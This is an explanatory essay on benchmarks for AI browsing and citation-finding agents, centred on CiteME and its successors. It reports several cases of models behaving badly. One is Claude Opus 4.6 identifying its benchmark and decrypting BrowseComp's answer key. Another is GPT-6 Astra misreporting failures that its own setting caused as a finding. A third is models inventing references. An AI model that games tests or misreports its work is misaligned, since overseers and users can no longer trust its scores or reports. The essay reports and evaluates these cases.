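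High scores are no longer limited to the most expensive closed models. Steel.dev, which keeps a public list of BrowseComp results, reports 91.2% for Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, and 84.0% for AREX-2, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters. Most of these figures come from the models' developers. In an outside test in August 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with its best search setup. The 95% range was 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes the 90.8% in OpenAI's table.

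BrowseComp's answers have leaked too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes them spreading through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. That goes well beyond the HAL examples, in which an agent came across a page of answers by chance and mostly continued its search.

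BrowseComp also tests only some of the skills AssistantBench tests. BrowseComp questions reward persistent searching and reading, which the leading systems do with search tools, code and high token limits (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The limit for Opus 5 was 10 million tokens. Many AssistantBench tasks depend instead on using a website's controls.

BU Bench, a set of 100 tasks on live websites from the company that makes Browser-Use, is a closer match. Its tasks involve navigating several pages, filling in forms and extracting information. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of them and GPT-5.5 came second with 68%. These percentages deserve some caution because the company chose the tasks and has an interest in good results. But AssistantBench requires the same kinds of actions, and the agents used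 the same library as in HAL's runs. A current model with a stable browser would very likely score far above o3's 38.8 on AssistantBench. The run might be expensive, since Fable 5's run on BU Bench cost $581, or nearly $6 per task.

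## CiteME: finding the paper that a passage cites

Each passage in CiteME has the marker [CITATION] in place of the missing reference. The task doesn't involve the maps, filters and booking pages that troubled agents on AssistantBench. On the project's website, Press and colleagues give the example of a sentence about testing a model on a dataset of black and white handwritten digits. The answer is *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, which shares only one descriptive word, "handwritten", with the passage.

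### Choosing the passages by hand

Researchers had built datasets for this task before, but they had mostly extracted the passages automatically. Press and colleagues took 50 passages from each of four such datasets and had experts label them. A passage counted as reasonable only if it met three conditions:

- It is attributable, meaning that the cited paper provides evidence for the statement. A sentence saying that the experiments use the settings from [CITATION] fails, because it gives no hint of which paper that is.
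- It is unambiguous, meaning that only one paper fits.
- It is non-trivial, meaning that it doesn't contain the cited authors' names or an acronym from the title.

| Share of passages (%) | arXiv | RefSeer | ACL-200 | FullTextPeerRead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 10 | 24 | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| Ambiguous | 50 | 28 | 42 | 26 | 36.5 |
| Unattributable | 30 | 32 | 18 | 34 | 28.5 |
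| Trivial | 10 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

The experts applied a strict rule, labeling any passage that cited more than one paper as ambiguous, even though a reader might still be able to identify the right one. But for many of the other passages, identifying the cited paper really was impossible, so a low score on them would be weak evidence about the system.

For CiteME, four graduate students in machine learning looked for passages that cited a single paper and gave enough context to find it. They kept a passage if at least two of them judged it reasonable, and they edited some slightly. One suitable passage mentions a database of 10,297 papers submitted to a conference between 2018 and 2022, details that someone can use in a search engine.

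This makes CiteME a cleaner test than the older datasets, but its passages are less typical. If only about a fifth of ordinary citation passages are reasonable in this sense, a CiteME score measures how well a system does on that fifth.

### How well people do

Press and colleagues gave 20 experts who had not helped build the benchmark five random passages each, with a two-minute limit for each passage. The experts found the right paper 69.7% of the time and took 38.2 seconds on average. Press and colleagues note that people might do better with more time.

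Five more experts then tried passages that the first group had answered. The two experts who tried each passage agreed in 71% of cases, and at least one was right in 93%. So almost all the passages have an answer that an expert can find quickly.

The second test also suggests that 69.7% is a rough estimate of expert accuracy. Both experts were wrong on only 7% of the repeated passages, and they agreed on 71%, so both were right on at least 64%. Just one was right on at most 29%, which puts the experts' average accuracy on these passages at 78.5% or more. Either these passages were easier or the second group was better at the task.

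### What the filter does to the gap

The students had collected 254 candidate passages. Press and colleagues ran GPT-4o on each one five times without internet access or other tools, and removed the 124 (about 49%) that it could answer from memory. GPT-4o without tools therefore scores 0% on the remaining passages.

In their slides for the NeurIPS conference, Press and colleagues put human accuracy of 69.7% next to GPT-4o's 0%. A gap of 70 points is mostly a product of the filter. Nobody tested people on the 124 discarded passages, but it is possible to estimate what the gap would have been on the full set. If people had found 69.7% of the discarded passages too, they would have led GPT-4o by 21 points. If they had found every one, which is conceivable because models tend to memorize well-known papers, they would have scored about 84% and led by 36 points. (GPT-4o had five tries at each passage,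 so with a single try its score would have been somewhat lower and the gap wider.)

The first section's objection to filtering therefore applies to this comparison with people, but not to using CiteME to test searching.

### Searching, reading and selecting

Press and colleagues also built an agent, CiteAgent, which works with Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The model writes down its reasoning before each action and has three commands:

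- **Search** returns the top ten papers for a query, with their abstracts and citation counts. The model can sort them by relevance or by number of citations.
- **Read** returns the full text of a paper if there is a free PDF.
- **Select** gives a paper as the answer and ends the run.

The software hides the paper that the passage came from, because its bibliography would give the answer away. It also hides any paper published later. After 14 actions, it prompts the model to choose a paper.

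The project's website shows a complete run with GPT-4o. The passage says that a system can solve ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, "to high accuracy using only local information", and later mentions "local texture features". GPT-4o first searched for "ImageNet solved with local information" and found nothing suitable. Adding words from the rest of the passage, it then searched for "ImageNet high accuracy using local texture features". The results included *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, which GPT-4o read and selected as the match.

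The run took four actions, which is typical. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus succeeded, they usually needed five or fewer.

### The 2024 scores

SPECTER2, the best earlier system according to Press and colleagues, scored 0%. It turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers used it to compare each passage with the title and abstract of every paper on Semantic Scholar, and counted only the closest match. It might have scored higher if they had accepted a correct paper anywhere in its ten closest matches.

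Language models without tools scored between 4.2% and 18.5% in the main experiments, except for GPT-4o, which scored 0%. CiteAgent with GPT-4o reached 35.3%. Press and colleagues later added newer models. The table gives each model's best result, with or without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | No tools (%) | Search only (%) | Search and read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
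| Claude 3 Opus | 18.5 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 5.9 | 21.0 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2 | 43.7 | 40.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 8.4 | 29.4 | 27.7 |
| o1-mini | 16.0 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| o1-preview | 38.7 | not tested | 61.3 |

Search helped every model that was tested with it. Reading whole papers made much less difference, and most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. For many passages, the abstract is probably enough to identify the cited paper.

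The score of o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, is the hardest to interpret. It got 61.3% with tools and 38.7% without them. The filter had removed only what GPT-4o had memorized, and Press and colleagues take the 38.7% as a sign that o1-preview had memorized much of the set.

A rough correction is to assume that a model with tools still correctly answers everything it could answer from memory. By searching, o1-preview then found 22.6 of the remaining 61.3 points, or 37%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 34.5 of the remaining 90.8, or 38%. On this estimate, the two were about equally good at searching, and o1-preview's lead came from memory. The comparison is slightly unfair to o1-preview, because the papers it didn't remember were probably more obscure than the ones Claude didn't remember.

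Identifying a paper from memory isn't always cheating, though. The human test didn't exclude it, and an expert who names a paper in 38 seconds may well have known it already.

### Stopping one step short

Press and colleagues examined 50 passages that CiteAgent with GPT-4o got wrong. It had misunderstood half of them. One passage credits Reed and colleagues with generating images from text by training a conditional GAN, a type of image generator, and the missing citation is for the conditional GAN itself. GPT-4o included "Reed" and "text-guided image generation" in its search, which belonged to a different citation.

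In another 32%, GPT-4o understood the passage but accepted a paper that only roughly matched it. In one case, it was asked for a study showing that human vision copes better with noise than neural networks do, even after the networks have trained on noise. It chose a paper that compared people and machines but didn't cover training on noise, though that paper cited the right one.

In the last 18%, GPT-4o read a description of the right paper in another paper and selected that other paper instead. In one run, it named in its explanation Hahn, who wrote the paper it needed.

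So in half of the failures, the agent had correctly identified what to look for but stopped searching too early, often when one more search would have found the right paper. These failures are more encouraging than the first kind because better instructions, or a model that searches for longer, might fix them.

### Level with people by 2025

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends CiteAgent with new commands. The most useful one lets the model search the text of papers, which helps when the title and abstract don't mention the relevant detail or when no PDF is available. Another shows the model the text around the passage.

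They also repeated the original experiment five times. CiteAgent with GPT-4o averaged 35.4%, almost exactly the published figure.

| System | Accuracy over five runs (%) |
|---|---|
| CiteAgent, GPT-4o | 35.4 |
| CiteGuard, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2 |
| CiteGuard, GPT-4o | 45.1 |
| CiteGuard, Qwen3 | 53.1 |
| CiteGuard, Kimi K2 | 59.7 |
| CiteGuard, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1 |

Choi and colleagues give a human score of 69.2%, slightly below the original 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1 points below their figure, a gap of between one and two passages out of 130, so the two are effectively level. DeepSeek-R1 cost about half a cent per passage.

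The people in the original test saw only the passage, while CiteGuard could ask for the surrounding text. This difference seems to matter little, since Kimi K2 lost just 2 points without the surrounding text. Memorization is a greater worry, because CiteME had been public for months when DeepSeek-R1 came out. Choi and colleagues checked some short successful runs and found that the models built their queries from words in the passage and didn't search for the right title. That check wouldn't detect whether a model recognized a familiar title among the results.

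CiteGuard passes the human score when it is allowed several tries. With Kimi K2, its score rose from 60.0% to 75.4% when it could make three suggestions. With DeepSeek-R1, its answers from ten separate runs included the right paper 84.6% of the time. These figures are relevant to a researcher willing to look through a short list, but they aren't comparable with a person's single answer.

Some answers marked wrong were acceptable. Choi and colleagues asked annotators whether the suggested papers supported the passage at least as well as the original citation. By that standard, GPT-4o's score rose from 45.1% to 62.9%, and Kimi K2's from 59.7% to 71.6%. Press and colleagues had tried to select passages that only one paper would fit, but evidently some passages fit more than one.

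CiteME's leaderboard lists nothing newer than 2024. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so a leading model from late 2026 using CiteGuard's commands would very likely beat the human score.

The newest results come from *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on a different set, 299 passages from papers published in 2025. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, found 72.0% of the cited papers, and GPT-5.4-mini found 63.7%. A model with only 4 billion parameters rose from 49.4% to 59.8% after training on the task.

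Nobody has measured human accuracy on these passages, so Gemma's 72.0% doesn't show that it beat people. The passages are also probably easier than CiteME's, because Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if a simple search using its own words returned the right paper among the top 20 results. Searching for a passage's first eight meaningful words and taking the top result gave the right paper 35.5% of the time.

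The experiment separates failures to find the right paper from failures to choose it, which a single score combines. The right paper appeared in GPT-5.4-mini's search results for 70.9% of the passages, and when it did, the model chose it 89.8% of the time. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from searching for the wrong thing.

### Invented references

Finding the right source matters more now that people use language models to write papers. Models sometimes invent references, and the human authors miss some of them. The 2025 CiteGuard paper mentions a check of 300 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, that found more than 50 invented citations. According to the ATTRICITE paper, large-scale audits had found nonexistent references in scientific papers by 2026. One of these audits concerns 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences.

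An agent like CiteAgent can't invent a paper, because it has to select one from the search results. It can still attach a real paper to a claim the paper doesn't support, which is harder for a reader to notice than a nonexistent title. CiteAudit, another 2026 benchmark, tests whether systems can check that a reference supports the claim it is cited for.

### Was CiteME a test of research assistants?

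Press and colleagues concluded in 2024 that agents were "not yet ready for automated paper discovery". This was fair for the systems they tested, because an assistant that returns the wrong paper two times out of three creates more checking than it saves, at least if it gives only one answer. But the conclusion was soon out of date, since an open model had matched the experts by October 2025.

"Paper discovery" is also a broad name for the task. Each CiteME passage describes a particular paper that somebody has already decided is worth citing. A researcher starting a new project often doesn't know whether a relevant paper exists, and has to decide when to stop looking with no known answer to check against.

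Press and colleagues also claimed that methods which succeed on CiteME would probably be useful for finding sources for claims in general. The evidence on this is mixed. In the CiteGuard experiments, Kimi K2 found 59.7% of the papers on CiteME, 55.0% on 20 passages from physics and mathematics, and only 28.3% on 20 biomedical passages. With so few passages, the last two scores are imprecise, but the biomedical drop is too large to be due to chance alone. CiteGuard's lead over CiteAgent was also smaller on these passages than on CiteME, which Choi and colleagues attributed to differences in subject matter and citation style.

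The ATTRICITE experiment is more favourable to the claim. Training the small model on computer science passages also raised its score on 143 biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%. The skill of searching for papers seems to carry over between fields, though scores are lower in the new one. Both experiments used only scientific papers, so we don't know from them how well the same methods would trace a claim in a newspaper or a government report.

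Beyond finding sources, Press and colleagues hoped for a system that would check every claim a language model makes and discard the incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues tested a small part of this by showing GPT-4o a passage and a paper and asking whether the citation was right. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong paper, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the right ones when it saw the abstract and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. A checker like that would discard most properly cited claims. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may do much better, but the test shows that checking a citation is a separate task from finding it.

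Research assistants do a lot besides finding citations. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

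Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% there doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

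Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, although those two have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These results come from one organization grading a few of its own tasks against a demanding standard. But CiteME could never have detected a mistake like the one with the output limit, because each of its passages comes with a question already framed and an answer that a program can check.
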